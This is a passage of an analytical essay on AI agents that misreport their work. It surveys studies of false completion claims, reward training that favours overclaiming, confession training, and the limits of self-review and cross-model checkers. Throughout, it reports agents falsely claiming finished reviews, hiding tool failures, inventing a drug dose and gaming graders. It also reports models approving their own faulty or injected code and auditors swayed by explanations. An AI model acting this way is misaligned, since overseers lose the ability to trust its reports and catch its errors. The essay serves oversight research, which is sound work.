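In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) collected 6,623 failures that users had described on Reddit. In 10.3% of them, the agent had misreported its own actions. Mittal and colleagues warn against treating such shares as measures of how common each failure is, and their own data support the warning. They asked experienced users whether they had encountered each of 23 kinds of failure, with 14 to 17 people judging each kind, and the answers had almost no correlation (0.03) with how often each kind appeared on Reddit. Participants also thought that the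 most serious failures were the hardest to notice, which is another reason not to measure false reports by counting complaints.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI publish

Developers now check for inaccurate reports themselves. Smyth and colleagues cite several system cards, in which companies describe a model and its safety tests. Anthropic's cards for its Claude 5 models include a score for "false completion claims", and Anthropic acknowledges that Opus 5 "can relay claims from subagents to users without verifying them". OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 lists "overclaiming success" among the model's misaligned behaviours when coding.

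The faults admitted in these cards are credible because neither company gains by inventing them. A good score would be weaker evidence, because the company that built the model also chose the test and reported the result. OverclaimBench has the advantage that outsiders gave the same tasks to both companies' models. When their reviews were incomplete, the three GPT-5.6 models misled the reader in 93.6% of cases and the three Claude models in 73%. In those misleading cases, OpenAI's models used silence and explicit false claims about equally often, while Anthropic's nearly always made an explicit false claim.

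### Why the percentages can't be compared

| Study | What it counts | Out of | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smyth and colleagues | reports that hide or deny unread files | 774 incomplete reviews | 80.4% |
| Guo and colleagues | answers that don't mention the broken tool | tasks with an unreadable file | 62.5% |
| Yang and colleagues | reports with at least one unfaithful claim | 435 reports | 37.2% |
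| Tang and colleagues | episodes of misreporting | 16,118 objections by developers | 22.6% |
| Mittal and colleagues | misreported actions | 6,623 failures described on Reddit | 10.3% |

A single agent could produce figures as far apart as these without changing its behaviour. Suppose it writes 100 reports with five claims each, and 30 of the 500 claims, spread over 24 reports, are false. Ten of the reports cover tasks in which a tool broke, and the agent hides the failure in eight of them. Users object 40 times, and six of their objections are about a false report. The agent's rate of misreporting is then 6% of claims, 24% of reports, 80% of tasks with a broken tool or 15% of objections, depending on what is counted.

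The studies are also not fully independent of each other. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich used SWE-chat, as did Yang and colleagues, and it supplied more than a quarter of the sessions that Tang and colleagues studied. Yang and colleagues also started from Tang and colleagues' list to find their admitted cases. The laboratory tests used their own tasks and logs, so they are better evidence that the problem isn't limited to one collection.

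### Intent

Each of these measurements either compares a report with a record or counts cases where a user objected to a report, so none depends on whether the agent meant to mislead anyone. When Sonnet 5 claimed to have read 240 proofs after opening one, it may have been lying in some sense, it may have lost track of what it had done, or training may have taught it that reports of complete reviews earn approval. In all three cases the claim is false, and a reader who relies on it will miss the same defects. An agent can also overclaim in good faith by repeating a subagent's false statement.

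Guo and colleagues use the word "deception", but their definition requires only that the report makes a task look successful when the log shows that it failed. Some of their logs come closer to showing that the agent knew its report was false. One agent searched for the dose of a medicine, printed that it had found none, and then gave the user a specific dose with an explanation. The printed result makes an innocent oversight less likely, but it doesn't establish a motive.

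### The missing comparison with people

These results show that relying on an agent's report alone is risky. They don't show that agents are less reliable than the people who would otherwise do the work, because none of the studies gave the same tasks to people. People misreport their work too. The auditors in Gujarat often reported compliance falsely, and an engineer who has to vet 240 proofs by Friday might well open forty and mark all of them as reviewed. People's summaries of their own work also leave out most of what they did.

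Researchers could compare agents with human engineers by paying engineers to do the five reviews in OverclaimBench on computers that log which lines appear on the screen. The result would depend on how much time the engineers had, how bored they were and what they stood to lose if somebody caught them overclaiming, so a fair comparison would have to vary these conditions. A company choosing between an agent and a contractor needs this comparison, but one that already uses agents can decide how closely to check them from the agents' error rates on its own kind of work.

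## Does an AI agent gain anything from a false report?

Investors distrust a company's own accounts because its managers may gain by misleading them. An AI agent has no salary, bonus or career, and it gets nothing for telling a user that a broken program works. If a conflict of interest requires someone who can benefit from it, agents probably don't have one.

The argument for auditing requires only that favourable reports bring the performer more of something than honest ones do, and that the performer's reporting responds to the difference. For AI agents, both conditions can arise during training, before any user gives them work.

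### How training can reward a false claim

Developers train agents partly by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task several times, and a grader (usually a program or another model) gives each attempt a score, called the reward. Training then makes attempts like the higher-scoring ones more likely. The agent receives no reward when it later works for a user, but it keeps the habits that scored well in training.

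This is more like letting polluting plants pick their auditors than like paying an auditor a bonus. When plants pick, the market can fill with lenient auditors even if no auditor changes how they work.

Suppose a grader reads an agent's report and spot-checks the work. It gives 1 point for finished work and 0.3 for an honest report that part of the task remains undone. If the agent falsely claims to have finished, the grader catches it 40% of the time and gives 0. Otherwise it gives the full point. When the agent has failed to finish a task, the expected rewards are

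- honest report: 0.3
- false report: 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.6

The false report receives twice as much reward, so training makes false reports more common on tasks like this one. If the agent occasionally falsely claims success by accident, training will reinforce that behavior, even if the agent doesn't understand the grader or intend to fool it.

If the grader catches a share q of false claims and gives h for an honest admission, a false report scores higher on average than an honest one whenever 1 − q is greater than h. The developer of this agent could remove the incentive by catching more than 70% of false claims, by giving more than 0.6 for an honest admission, or by deducting points for false claims. If the grader deducted a full point for each claim it caught, a false report would score only 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 on average.

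An agent that finishes the task gains nothing from a false report, because the true report earns the full point. Smyth and colleagues suggest that the pressure to overclaim therefore grows as tasks become harder or more tedious.

*Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) analyzes the extreme case, in which nobody verifies the outcome. Any bonus for claiming success, however small, then makes "it worked" the agent's best report, whatever happened. The model assumes that the agent chooses the report with the highest reward, so it describes the incentive rather than how real agents behave. A grader that ignores the report creates no such incentive, but it doesn't discourage false reports either. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) criticizes benchmarks for this, because they give a failed run the same score whether or not the agent claims success.

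### Testing the arithmetic

Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, tested a similar calculation by training small models under different rewards. In one task, the model must label a short program "correct" or "buggy". If it chooses "buggy", it must also give an input on which the program fails, which a checker can confirm. The model receives a reward of b for any "correct" label, without a check, and r for a confirmed bug.

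A model that answers "correct" on a buggy program is bluffing, and it always earns a reward of b. If it can find a failing input a share p of the time, and each valid input earns r, an honest attempt earns pr on average. Training should therefore preserve honesty if pr is greater than b. One of the models found a valid input 73.5% of the time before this training, so with r at 1, training should favor bluffing once b rises above 0.735.

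The prediction held up well across seven set-ups, which also included logic puzzles and school mathematics. The models stayed honest whenever an honest attempt initially earned more reward than the bluff. When it earned less, they usually stopped being honest, although honesty recovered in some runs where it earned only slightly less, because the models got better at honest attempts during training.

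When honest attempts earned three times as much reward as the bluff, both code models called about half of the correct programs buggy. This doesn't fit the idea of an agent working out what earns reward, because no input makes a correct program fail, so the answer could never earn them anything. An employee with a badly designed bonus would be unlikely to make that mistake. The models made it because rewarding "buggy" on one set of programs had made them say it more often on other programs too.

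The order of training also mattered. On the harder logic puzzles, models trained with a large reward for honesty and then a smaller one stayed at least 67% honest. Models trained with the smaller reward from the start fell to between 4% and 15% honest, and ended at no more than 47%. An agent's reporting depends on its whole training history, unlike a manager's conflict of interest, which depends mainly on what the manager stands to gain now.

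The experiment used small models that gave one-word verdicts with a supporting example, so it is good evidence for the mechanism but doesn't show much about how strongly it affects commercial agents.

### Evidence from larger models

The Qwen Team's *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) describes how training unintentionally produced false assurances. The team trained a model to simulate computer environments, for example by predicting what a terminal would display after a command, and another model scored the predictions. The simulator learned to insert phrases such as "operation completed successfully with all fields correctly populated", which raised its scores without making the predictions more accurate.

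The team responded by basing part of the reward on a program that checks correctness and ignores praise, telling the judge to require exact matches where the right output was predictable, and passing the judge only the prediction. The simulator was predicting a computer's output, not reporting on its own work, but a model that learns to reassure one judge could presumably learn to reassure others.

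According to Smyth and colleagues, OpenAI says its o3 model made false claims about its own actions because OpenAI's graders rewarded attempts that looked successful.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tested whether a model's honesty depends on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. They took versions of o3 from early and late in a training run that was meant to improve its abilities and included no safety training. They then trained two copies of each version on thousands of invented documents. In one copy's documents, the grader rewards finishing the task by any means, while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. The other copy's documents reverse the two preferences.

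Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool that it needed to finish a programming task.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards completion | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version also broke its promise at close to the 87% rate before it had seen any of the documents. Højmark and colleagues found a similar pattern when a model had to falsify a regulatory report to avoid bad consequences. The gap between the two beliefs was again small early in training and large later.

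This is the best evidence that a model's honesty can respond to reward, because the two copies differ only in what they learned about the grader and the leadership. But OpenAI never released these versions, and the experiment doesn't show how much of the effect would remain after safety training. The same sensitivity to reward can also encourage honesty, since the late version kept its promise 91% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded doing so.

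Evidence from ordinary use is less controlled. In Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (2026), the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt describes months of work with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 on long, difficult tasks. He asked Opus 4.5 to convert a program to a different way of running tasks. The agent wrote new versions of most functions but left the program using the old ones, so the existing tests passed without testing the new code. It described this as an "additive approach" that preserved compatibility. When he asked whether it had done the conversion, it replied that it hadn't.

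Greenblatt calls the pattern "apparent-success-seeking" and thinks the main cause is poor grading of tasks that are hard to check. He doesn't think the agents are deliberately planning to deceive. This is one person's experience of unusually demanding work, and he acknowledges that he often can't tell whether the cause is a bad incentive or a lack of ability.

### Incentive or honest mistake?

Many false reports have a more innocent explanation. The agent may have lost track of what it did over a long session, summarised it carelessly, or been unable to see that the work was wrong. Some of the cases Yang and colleagues collected look like this. One agent pushed a fix and reported that the live service was "deployed and healthy", but the health check it relied on had tested the previous version. Another cut a code checker's output to one line and announced "All clean", although that line showed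 only that the checker had run.

A careless employee could easily make either mistake. Several observations could help to separate such mistakes from the effects of training:

- **Direction.** Carelessness alone should make agents understate their success about as often as they overstate it. Complaints from users can't settle this, because few people object to a report that is too modest, but researchers could count both kinds of error in a random sample.
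- **Memory and ability.** If agents overclaim because they lose context or lack ability, they should do it less on work that fits in their memory, and stronger models should do it less than weaker ones. In OverclaimBench, all the files fitted. Within the Claude and GPT families, Smyth and colleagues found that more capable models misled the reader about as often as weaker ones once a review was incomplete.
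- **Size of the gap.** An agent that has lost count might easily miss one file in a hundred, but should notice that it has skipped most of them. Yet agents that had read less than a tenth of the material claimed a complete review about as often as agents that had read nearly all of it.
- **A direct question.** If the agent admits the gap as soon as somebody asks, as Greenblatt found, it had not lost the information. It may still have written a careless summary, because the question could have prompted it to look again.
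- **A change in reward.** If false reports become more or less common when only the model's beliefs about the grader change, memory and ability can't explain the difference.

An agent's own words can also help show whether it noticed that it was taking a shortcut. *BAITBENCH* (2026) gave agents machine-learning tasks in which they could take shortcuts to raise their score without doing the job properly. Two model judges agreed that agents had exploited a shortcut in 681 runs. In 291 of these (42.7%), the agent identified the shortcut in writing and presented it as a successful strategy. These agents had noticed the shortcut, but some may have thought it was allowed.

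Bottman and Oblomkov tested more directly for lost ability. After honesty had collapsed on the easier logic puzzles, they could still use a simple detector, fitted before training, to read the right answer from the model's internal activity. The model still had the information it needed to answer correctly, but had learned to give the wrong verdict.

A false report does not by itself show that an agent is gaming its grader. In *Hacking or Just Failing?* (2026), agents had to match orders with delivery records. One agent made a genuine attempt, failed, and overstated its accuracy. Another left some required orders out of its scope and wrote a literally true report.

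Both explanations can also apply to the same report. Weak ability may explain why the agent didn't finish, while training explains why it said it had. Smyth and colleagues add a third possibility, in which no grader ever rewarded a false claim. If training tasks were easy enough that the model always did what it reported, it could have learned to claim completion without learning that the claim must be true. A user would see the same false report, but a stricter grader wouldn't help. The developer would have to include training tasks that the model can't finish.

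Training is probably a major reason agents overstate what they did on long tasks, because lost context and weak ability don't explain the OverclaimBench results well. Training is much less likely to explain a miscounted list or a health check run on the wrong version.

### Rewarding the report separately from the work

Companies find it hard to reward honesty about failure. A manager who admits that a project failed may lose a bonus, a promotion or the respect of colleagues, and the company controls only some of these. The developer of an AI agent controls every reward the agent receives in training, and can score the work and the report separately.

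Yang and colleagues argue that evaluators and training pipelines should check whether a report is accurate separately from whether the task was finished, since an agent can report an unfinished task accurately or a finished one inaccurately. OpenAI tried a form of this when it trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking, as *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions* (Joglekar and colleagues, 2025) describes.

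1. The model does a task and gives its answer, which a grader scores in the usual way.
2. A new message asks for a confession. The model must list the instructions it was supposed to follow, judge whether it followed each one, and mention anything it was unsure about.
3. A grader scores the confession only for honesty.
4. This score affects only the confession. Admitting a fault doesn't lower the reward for the original answer, and denying it doesn't raise that reward.

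In the earlier example, an honest report of failure earned only 0.3, less than a false one. An honest confession can earn the full point because its score doesn't depend on whether the work succeeded. If the confession grader also catches only 40% of false statements, a false confession earns 0.6 on average and an honest one earns 1. Even a weak grader can make honesty score higher, provided that it accepts honest confessions more often than false ones.

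Joglekar and colleagues tested the model on tasks designed to provoke misbehaviour, such as ignoring instructions or exploiting a flawed test. On average, it misbehaved without confessing in 4.4% of cases. That is a share of all cases, not just those in which the model misbehaved, so it may make the model look more honest than it was. A model that misbehaved in 8.8% of cases and confessed in half of them would get the same figure. Training made confessions only modestly more honest, which suggests that the model was already fairly willing to admit faults when asked.

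Most of the missed confessions seem to have come from confusion rather than concealment, much like the false report about the database repair. The method also doesn't change the original answer, where a false claim of success still earns 0.6, and users see the confession only if they ask for it.

A grader that makes predictable mistakes is a more serious problem. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) explains that rewarding true answers normally makes honesty the best policy, and can do so even when evaluators make random mistakes. But if the model learns what causes the mistakes, it may gain by exploiting them. For example, if the confession grader never opens spreadsheets, a model could learn to confess to every fault except those in spreadsheets and still score perfectly.

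OpenAI has also rewarded honesty in the ordinary report. According to Smyth and colleagues, after o3 it trained models on impossible tasks and rewarded them for admitting failure. In OverclaimBench, the later GPT-5.6 models still falsely claimed a complete review in 48.4% of their incomplete reviews. This suggests that teaching an agent to admit that a task is impossible doesn't reliably teach it to admit that it left a possible task unfinished. It doesn't show that the training was useless, because the reviews were tedious but not impossible, and nobody tested the same models without the training.

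Neither result shows how well confessions would work on such reviews. Researchers could test this fairly easily by asking each agent for a confession after its brief and comparing the answer with the list of unread files.

### Human schemes that reward self-reporting

Aviation has a scheme somewhat like confession training. Since 1976, American pilots have been able to report their own mistakes to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System. A pilot who accidentally strays from an assigned altitude can send NASA a report, and NASA removes the names before sharing what it learns. If the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) discovers the violation some other way, it may still record the violation, but it will generally not fine the pilot or suspend the pilot's licence. To qualify for this protection, the pilot must have filed the report within ten days and had no other violation in the previous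 five years. Deliberate violations, crimes and accidents don't qualify.

NASA receives the reports because it has no power to punish pilots. Confession training similarly keeps the confession from affecting the reward for the answer. But the FAA offers pilots protection for filing a report and doesn't score its accuracy, whereas a model's developer has to judge whether each confession is true.

Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell analysed a different arrangement in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (1994). Suppose a factory that spills waste has a 10% chance of being caught and fined €1,000, so its expected fine is €100. If the law lets it confess and pay slightly under €100, it will confess. Spilling waste remains almost as costly as before, but inspectors no longer have to search for the factories that confess.

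By the same calculation, a false claim loses the agent an average of 0.4 points through the chance of getting caught. If the developer deducted slightly less than that for a confessed false claim, the agent would do better to confess than to stay silent. This would reveal false claims without making them less attractive, because the agent would still earn about 0.6 for making a false claim and confessing to it, compared with 0.3 for reporting honestly in the first place.

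Confession training imposes no penalty, so it doesn't discourage false claims either. Its advantage is that the developer learns which ones the grader missed, and can use them to build a grader that catches more than 40% of false claims.

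## Is another model, or a fresh copy of the same one, an independent checker?

Someone who wants a second opinion on an agent's work without hiring a person can ask the agent to review it, show it to the same model in a new session, or use a model from another company. Public descriptions of agents rarely make clear which of these happens. Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *When Agents Act Unwatched*, examined 63 papers, manuals and other documents about agents. Forty made clear how the agent used its tools, but only four made clear how independent its checker was.

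The choice between another model and a fresh copy matters because a checker can judge the work too leniently, or it can apply a strict standard and still miss the same error as the agent that did the work.

### Models rate their own work too kindly

A conversation with a model alternates between the user's turns and the model's. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, asked ten models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI to rate actions such as patches, which are changes to a program. They varied where the patch stood in the conversation:

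- the model wrote the patch and rated it in the same turn
- the patch stood in the model's earlier turn, and the user then asked for a rating
- the user pasted the patch into a new conversation and asked for a rating

Models tended to rate the same action as safer or more correct in the first two arrangements than in the third. Every model did this in at least some of the tests, which also covered handling emails and using a computer.

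More lenient ratings would do little harm if they rose equally for good and bad work, because a developer could raise the pass mark. Khullar and colleagues checked whether they did using AUROC, which is the chance that the model rates a randomly chosen patch that passes its tests above a randomly chosen one that fails. A tie counts as half. Random guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

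When the model rated patches in a new conversation, the AUROC was 0.99, so the ratings put about one in a hundred pairs of a correct and a faulty patch in the wrong order. The AUROC fell to 0.92 when the patch was in the model's earlier turn, and to 0.89, or about eleven wrong pairs in a hundred, when the model rated the patch in the same turn. Ratings of faulty patches rose more than ratings of correct ones.

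Some of the other effects were larger. In one test by Khullar and colleagues, the files contained hidden instructions to write unsafe code. Models that followed them were five times as likely to approve the resulting patch when it was their own earlier output. In another test, Claude Opus 4 sometimes leaked confidential documents by email. It rated some of these leaks 9 or 10 out of 10 for risk in a new conversation, but 0 just after it had sent the email. Shifts in the opposite direction were five to ten times less common.

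The bias depended on the model having produced the patch in the same conversation. It was much weaker, and often absent, when the patch in the model's earlier turn had really come from another model. Telling a model that it was the author had little effect. In a new conversation, average ratings typically differed by less than half a point out of ten between requests that named the model itself, another model or nobody as the author.

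Developers often test a checking model on stored examples that other models or people wrote. In the patch test, the AUROC on such examples was 0.99 in every arrangement, so a developer who saw only that figure would overestimate how well the model checks its own work.

The experiments used short, simple conversations, and nobody knows yet how strong the effect is at the end of a session with hundreds of actions. Giving a model more room to reason before it answered did not consistently reduce the bias.

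### A model can forget its work, but a person can't

An accountant who valued a building last month can't forget having done so, which is why the rules on self-review bring in a different accountant. Blinding in a clinical trial withholds one fact from an assessor, but it can't make a person forget earlier work. A model retains nothing from one session to the next except what somebody supplies, so whoever runs it can remove the whole conversation that produced a piece of work and keep all of the model's skill.

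A model has a fresh context when it sees the work in a new session, without the conversation that produced it. This should remove the leniency that Khullar and colleagues measured, since their new conversations were fresh contexts. It is less clear that a model with a fresh context finds more errors.

In *Cross-Context Review*, Song (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 write 30 pieces of code, technical tutorials and scripts for talks. Song planted five errors in each and had the same model review them in four ways.

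| Review | Planted errors found | Findings that matched a planted error |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh context, with the work only | 27.1% | 31.5% |
| Fresh context, with the work and the original request | 21.8% | 27.4% |
| Original session, one review | 28.3% | 26.2% |
| Original session, second review | 22.7% | 21.0% |

On a score that combines the two columns, a review in a fresh context scored clearly higher than a second review in the original session, but not clearly higher than a single review there. The single review found slightly more of the errors but also raised more false alarms. The first version of the paper claimed a clear advantage over both. Song withdrew the claim about the single review after discovering that one run of those reviews might not be unedited output from the model. Including that run would make the advantage over the single review significant, so the result is fragile.

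The model also hadn't made the planted errors itself. A model that misunderstood how a database works while writing a program may misunderstand it again in a fresh context, and a test with planted errors can't reveal this.

It seems better to give a reviewer the request and the work, but leave out the agent's explanation of why the work is right. A reviewer who doesn't know what the user wanted can't notice that a well-written program does the wrong job. For example, an agent studied by Yang and colleagues sent well-tested changes to the wrong place, and nothing in the code would have shown a reviewer the mistake. In Song's table, reviewers in a fresh context did somewhat better without the original request, but chance could explain the difference.

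### An experiment with 46 planted faults

*Who Verifies the Builder?* (Sion and April, 2026) compared an agent's own tests with tests by a separate checker. It used three small programs, one for documents and payments, one for room bookings and one for equipment loans.

1. An agent running on Claude Sonnet 5.5 received a written specification and a few simple tests. It wrote the program and its own tests, and revised both until everything passed.
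2. A checker in a fresh context, using the same model, wrote tests from the specification without seeing the program.
3. The checker then read the program and added more tests. To help it, the researchers showed it up to six slightly broken versions of the program that its tests had failed to catch.
4. The researchers ran the agent's tests and the checker's tests on versions of a correct program that each contained one planted fault.

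They repeated this five times for each program, and also ran it with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 as the checker.

| Who wrote the tests | Planted faults detected |
|---|---|
| The agent that wrote the program | 85.1% |
| Same model, fresh context, specification only | 90.6% |
| Same model, fresh context, specification and then program | 95.4% |
| GPT-5.5, fresh context, specification and then program | 85.1% |

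The faults that only the checker's tests caught involved subtle rules that the agent had implemented correctly but hadn't tested. For example, the payments program had to recognise a repeated payment request from the same user, even across login sessions. The agent got this right every time, but none of its tests would have caught a later change that broke the rule, whereas the checker's tests sometimes did.

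The checker that used the same model also raised gaps in the specification more often. Sion and April had deliberately left some points open, such as whether an empty payment key is valid. This checker raised that question in all five runs, while the original agent and GPT-5.5 never did.

The agent and the checker detected 34 of the 46 faults equally often, so the comparison between them depends on the other twelve. The checker did better on eleven of those and the agent on one. That split would be unlikely if the two were equally good, but the twelve faults came from only two programs. Seven were in the booking program and none were in the loans program. The other five were in the program that Sion and April had written themselves and revised after a pilot.

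It is also hard to credit the fresh context alone, because the checker did a lot of extra work and had the broken versions to learn from. A fairer comparison would give the original agent the same time and help in its own session. Song's result suggests that the original agent might still have done worse, since a second review in the original session did worse than one in a fresh context. Nobody has tested this on these programs.

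Sion and April conclude that independence of context mattered more than independence of model. This is a fair summary of their data, but the experiment could not show the main danger of using the same model twice, which is that a copy may misread the specification in the same way as the original. The agent's programs were all correct, so there was no misreading for a copy to repeat.

### How often will both miss the same error?

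Suppose the performer and the checker each miss a given error with probability p, and the correlation between their misses is ρ. If ρ is 0, the checker still has probability p of missing an error that the performer missed, and if ρ is 1, the two always miss the same errors.

If the misses are independent, the chance that both miss an error is p × p. Otherwise the covariance of the two misses has to be added. Covariance is the correlation multiplied by the two standard deviations, and a yes-or-no event with probability p has a standard deviation of √(p(1−p)). The covariance is therefore ρp(1−p), so that

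chance that both miss = p² + ρp(1−p)

With p = 0.2, the performer misses 20 errors out of 100, and the checker's value depends almost entirely on ρ.

| Correlation ρ | Both miss | Errors the checker catches, of the 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.04 + 0 = 4% | 16 |
| 0.5 | 0.04 + 0.08 = 12% | 8 |
| 1 | 0.04 + 0.16 = 20% | 0 |

In general, the checker catches a share (1−p)(1−ρ) of the errors that got past the performer. A correlation ρ of 0.5 therefore halves the share caught, however good the checker is.

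Engineers had hoped to make software safer by having several teams write the same program separately, since different teams would presumably make different mistakes. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested this idea in 1986. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) recounts that 27 versions written separately to one specification failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Later theorists explained that some inputs are hard, so even people who share nothing tend to fail on the same ones. Two copies of a model face the same hard inputs and also share the same training.

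### Do more checkers help?

If one checker shares some of the performer's blind spots, people might add more checkers to compensate. The usual measure of the benefit is the number of independent checkers that would be worth as much as n correlated ones.

Average the errors of n checkers, each of which errs with probability p. If they are independent, the variance of the average is p(1−p)/n. If each pair has correlation ρ, the variance is larger by a factor of 1 + (n−1)ρ. Setting this equal to the variance for independent checkers gives

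effective number of checkers = n / (1 + (n−1)ρ)

At ρ = 0.5, two checkers are worth 1.33 independent ones and ten are worth 1.82. Adding more never brings the effective number to 2, because the formula approaches 1/ρ from below.

This measures how much information a panel's average vote contains. It doesn't measure how often an error will escape every member, which is what matters if one objection is enough to stop the work. Ghanem and Al-Bander show that panels with the same correlation between pairs of checkers can differ widely in how often they all miss an error. If each checker misses 10% of errors and the correlation between any two is about 0.44, two checkers will both miss 4.9%. If the correlation arises because some errors are invisible to every copy of the model, nine checkers will still all miss 4.6%. If it arises because errors vary in difficulty, and each checker has some chance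 of catching nearly all of them, nine will all miss only 0.9%. Comparing checkers in pairs can't distinguish these cases, so a developer who wants to know whether a fifth or ninth check is worth paying for has to test larger groups.

### How correlated are models' errors?

Researchers have measured ρ mostly for models that act as judges. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families on 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested models on choosing the better of two answers. *SynthAVE* (2026) used 21 judges, some of them the same model with different instructions, to check labels for products in online shops.

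| Study | Judges | Mean correlation of errors | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli | 9, from seven families | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| Hossain and colleagues | 10, from five small open-weight models | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| Hossain and colleagues | 3: GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| *SynthAVE* | 21 | 0.36 | 2.6 |

In Kohli's study, the majority vote of nine judges was right on 72.0% of the questions, almost the same as the best single judge (71.8%). A majority vote of nine independent judges with the same error rates would have been right on about 94%. All nine were wrong on 51 questions, whereas fewer than one such question would be expected if their errors were independent. Some of these answers may not be real mistakes, since Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as the right answer and deliberately included questions on which people disagree. People's errors were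 also correlated, but less so, with Kohli's effective numbers for human annotators ranging from 4.0 to 5.8.

The three strongest models in the study by Hossain and colleagues came from three different companies and were right 91% to 93% of the time, but they made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. Across all six of the leading models tested, judges from different companies had a correlation of 0.42, close to the 0.40 among three Google models. *SynthAVE* gives more reason to use different companies, reporting correlations of 0.34 between model families and 0.53 within them. Using a checker from another company may therefore reduce shared errors, but by much less than one might expect.

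Leading models and small open-weight ones shared far fewer errors, with a correlation of 0.07. The correlation is low partly because a judge that errs 8% of the time and one that errs 34% of the time can't make all the same errors. A panel that mixed both kinds was also less accurate than the three strongest models alone, at 91.5% compared with 93.3%.

None of these studies had models check reports of an agent's work, so the correlation there could be higher or lower. *Verification Mirage* (2026) comes closer to testing whether a copy is a good checker. Models judged answers to questions about medical images without being told which model had written each one. Every model was more likely to accept a wrong answer if it had produced that answer itself, even after adjusting for how lenient each judge was and how convincing each model's errors were. A fresh context can hide who did the work,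 but a copy of the same model still has the weaknesses that led to the error.

### Why a different model may not be better

In Sion and April's experiment, GPT-5.5 did worse than the copy of Claude on 13 of the 46 faults and better on none. If copies share blind spots, GPT-5.5 should have had an advantage, but the result is compatible with that theory for at least three reasons.

First, the correlation is only half of the calculation, and the checker's own error rate is the other half. If the performer misses errors with probability a and the checker with probability b, the chance that both miss is

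ab + ρ√(a(1−a)b(1−b))

If the performer misses 20% of errors, a copy that also misses 20%, with a correlation of 0.5 between their misses, lets 12% of all errors through. Another company's model that misses half of all errors lets 14% through, so it is the worse choice even though its correlation with the performer is only 0.2. Sion and April acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of changing company from that of a difference in ability. GPT-5.5 also used about 70,000 tokens (the units of text used to measure a model's work) per run, against 126,000 for Claude, so it may have done less checking.

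In *Hard2Verify* (2025), Claude Sonnet 4, one of the weaker models tested, couldn't identify the errors in stronger models' answers to difficult mathematical problems. It came from a different company than the other models, but that didn't help because it couldn't follow the mathematics.

Second, the experiment involved no shared misunderstandings. The agent had read the specification correctly, so a checker with a different way of reading it had no misreading to correct.

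Third, GPT-5.5 replaced the copy of Claude instead of being used alongside it. A checker that finds fewer errors can still be worth adding if it finds different ones. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) tested this on the same 30 pieces of work, with GPT-5.4 and two of Google's Gemini models as outside reviewers. On its own, GPT-5.4 did not do significantly better than Claude in a fresh context. But one review by GPT-5.4 and one by Claude found a combined 56.7% of the planted errors, compared with 42.7% for two reviews by Claude. Two reviews by the same model overlapped more than reviews by different models, as the theory predicts.

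This is the most direct evidence that a second model helps, but it doesn't prove that the difference between the models was the reason. The mixed pair was not significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so GPT-5.4 may just have been the stronger reviewer. Gemini 2.5 Flash, the lightest model, did no better alone than Claude did when reviewing its own work.

In the broadest study, *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025), models judged solutions to mathematics problems, puzzles and factual questions. The study measured how much more often a solution was right if the judge had accepted it. This gain was largest when the solution came from a different family of models and smallest when a model judged its own solutions. It shrank as the judge's answers became more like the solver's. Models that were better at solving the problems were more likely to accept their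 own wrong solutions.

Lu and colleagues suggest a less worrying reason for part of this. Some newer models check their answers as they work, so they have less to gain from checking them again. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of answers from one newer family, compared with 1% or 2% in older families. The study used open models of up to 72 billion parameters, which are much weaker than today's leading ones, and the judges assessed answers rather than long pieces of work.

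If the budget allows only one check, a capable model in a fresh context is probably a better choice than a weaker model from another company. If it allows two, it makes sense to use capable models from different companies. Where a simple program can do the job, it is better than either option. A program that compares an invoice with a delivery note, or lists which files an agent opened, shares none of the agent's training. Ghanem and Al-Bander therefore reserve their highest grade of technical independence for arrangements that include such checks. But a program tests only what its author thought to test, and if it reads its data through the same faulty connection as the agent, it will repeat the agent's mistake.

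### When the audited model explains itself

An independent checker can lose some of its independence during the check. *Who Audits the Auditors?*, a May 2026 essay by Rohit Krishnan on the blog Strange Loop Canon, describes an experiment with 150 borderline cases. One model made a decision, such as approving a purchase or certifying another model for use, with some evidence but not enough to satisfy the policy. A second model audited the decision and gave a first verdict in private. In most versions, the first model could then explain its decision before the auditor gave a final verdict.

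In one case, a model up for certification did well overall but badly at supporting small businesses. The auditor correctly objected that the evidence didn't satisfy the policy on such weaknesses. The first model conceded this but proposed certifying the candidate anyway, with a disclosure and further tests.

When the first model replied, the auditor went from objecting to accepting in 12% of cases, usually with caveats, despite receiving no new evidence. Reminding the auditor to stay independent and not to mistake a polished explanation for evidence reduced this to 4%. When the first model couldn't reply, the auditor wrongly accepted none of the cases, but there were only 25. If the true rate were 12%, there would be about a 4% chance of seeing none in 25. The cases were also deliberately borderline, so we can infer little from the 12% about audits in general.

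The auditor had noticed the problem in these cases, so neither leniency towards its own work nor a shared blind spot explains its behaviour. It acted more like a company's auditor under pressure to accept a convenient estimate, although nobody paid the model or could dismiss it.

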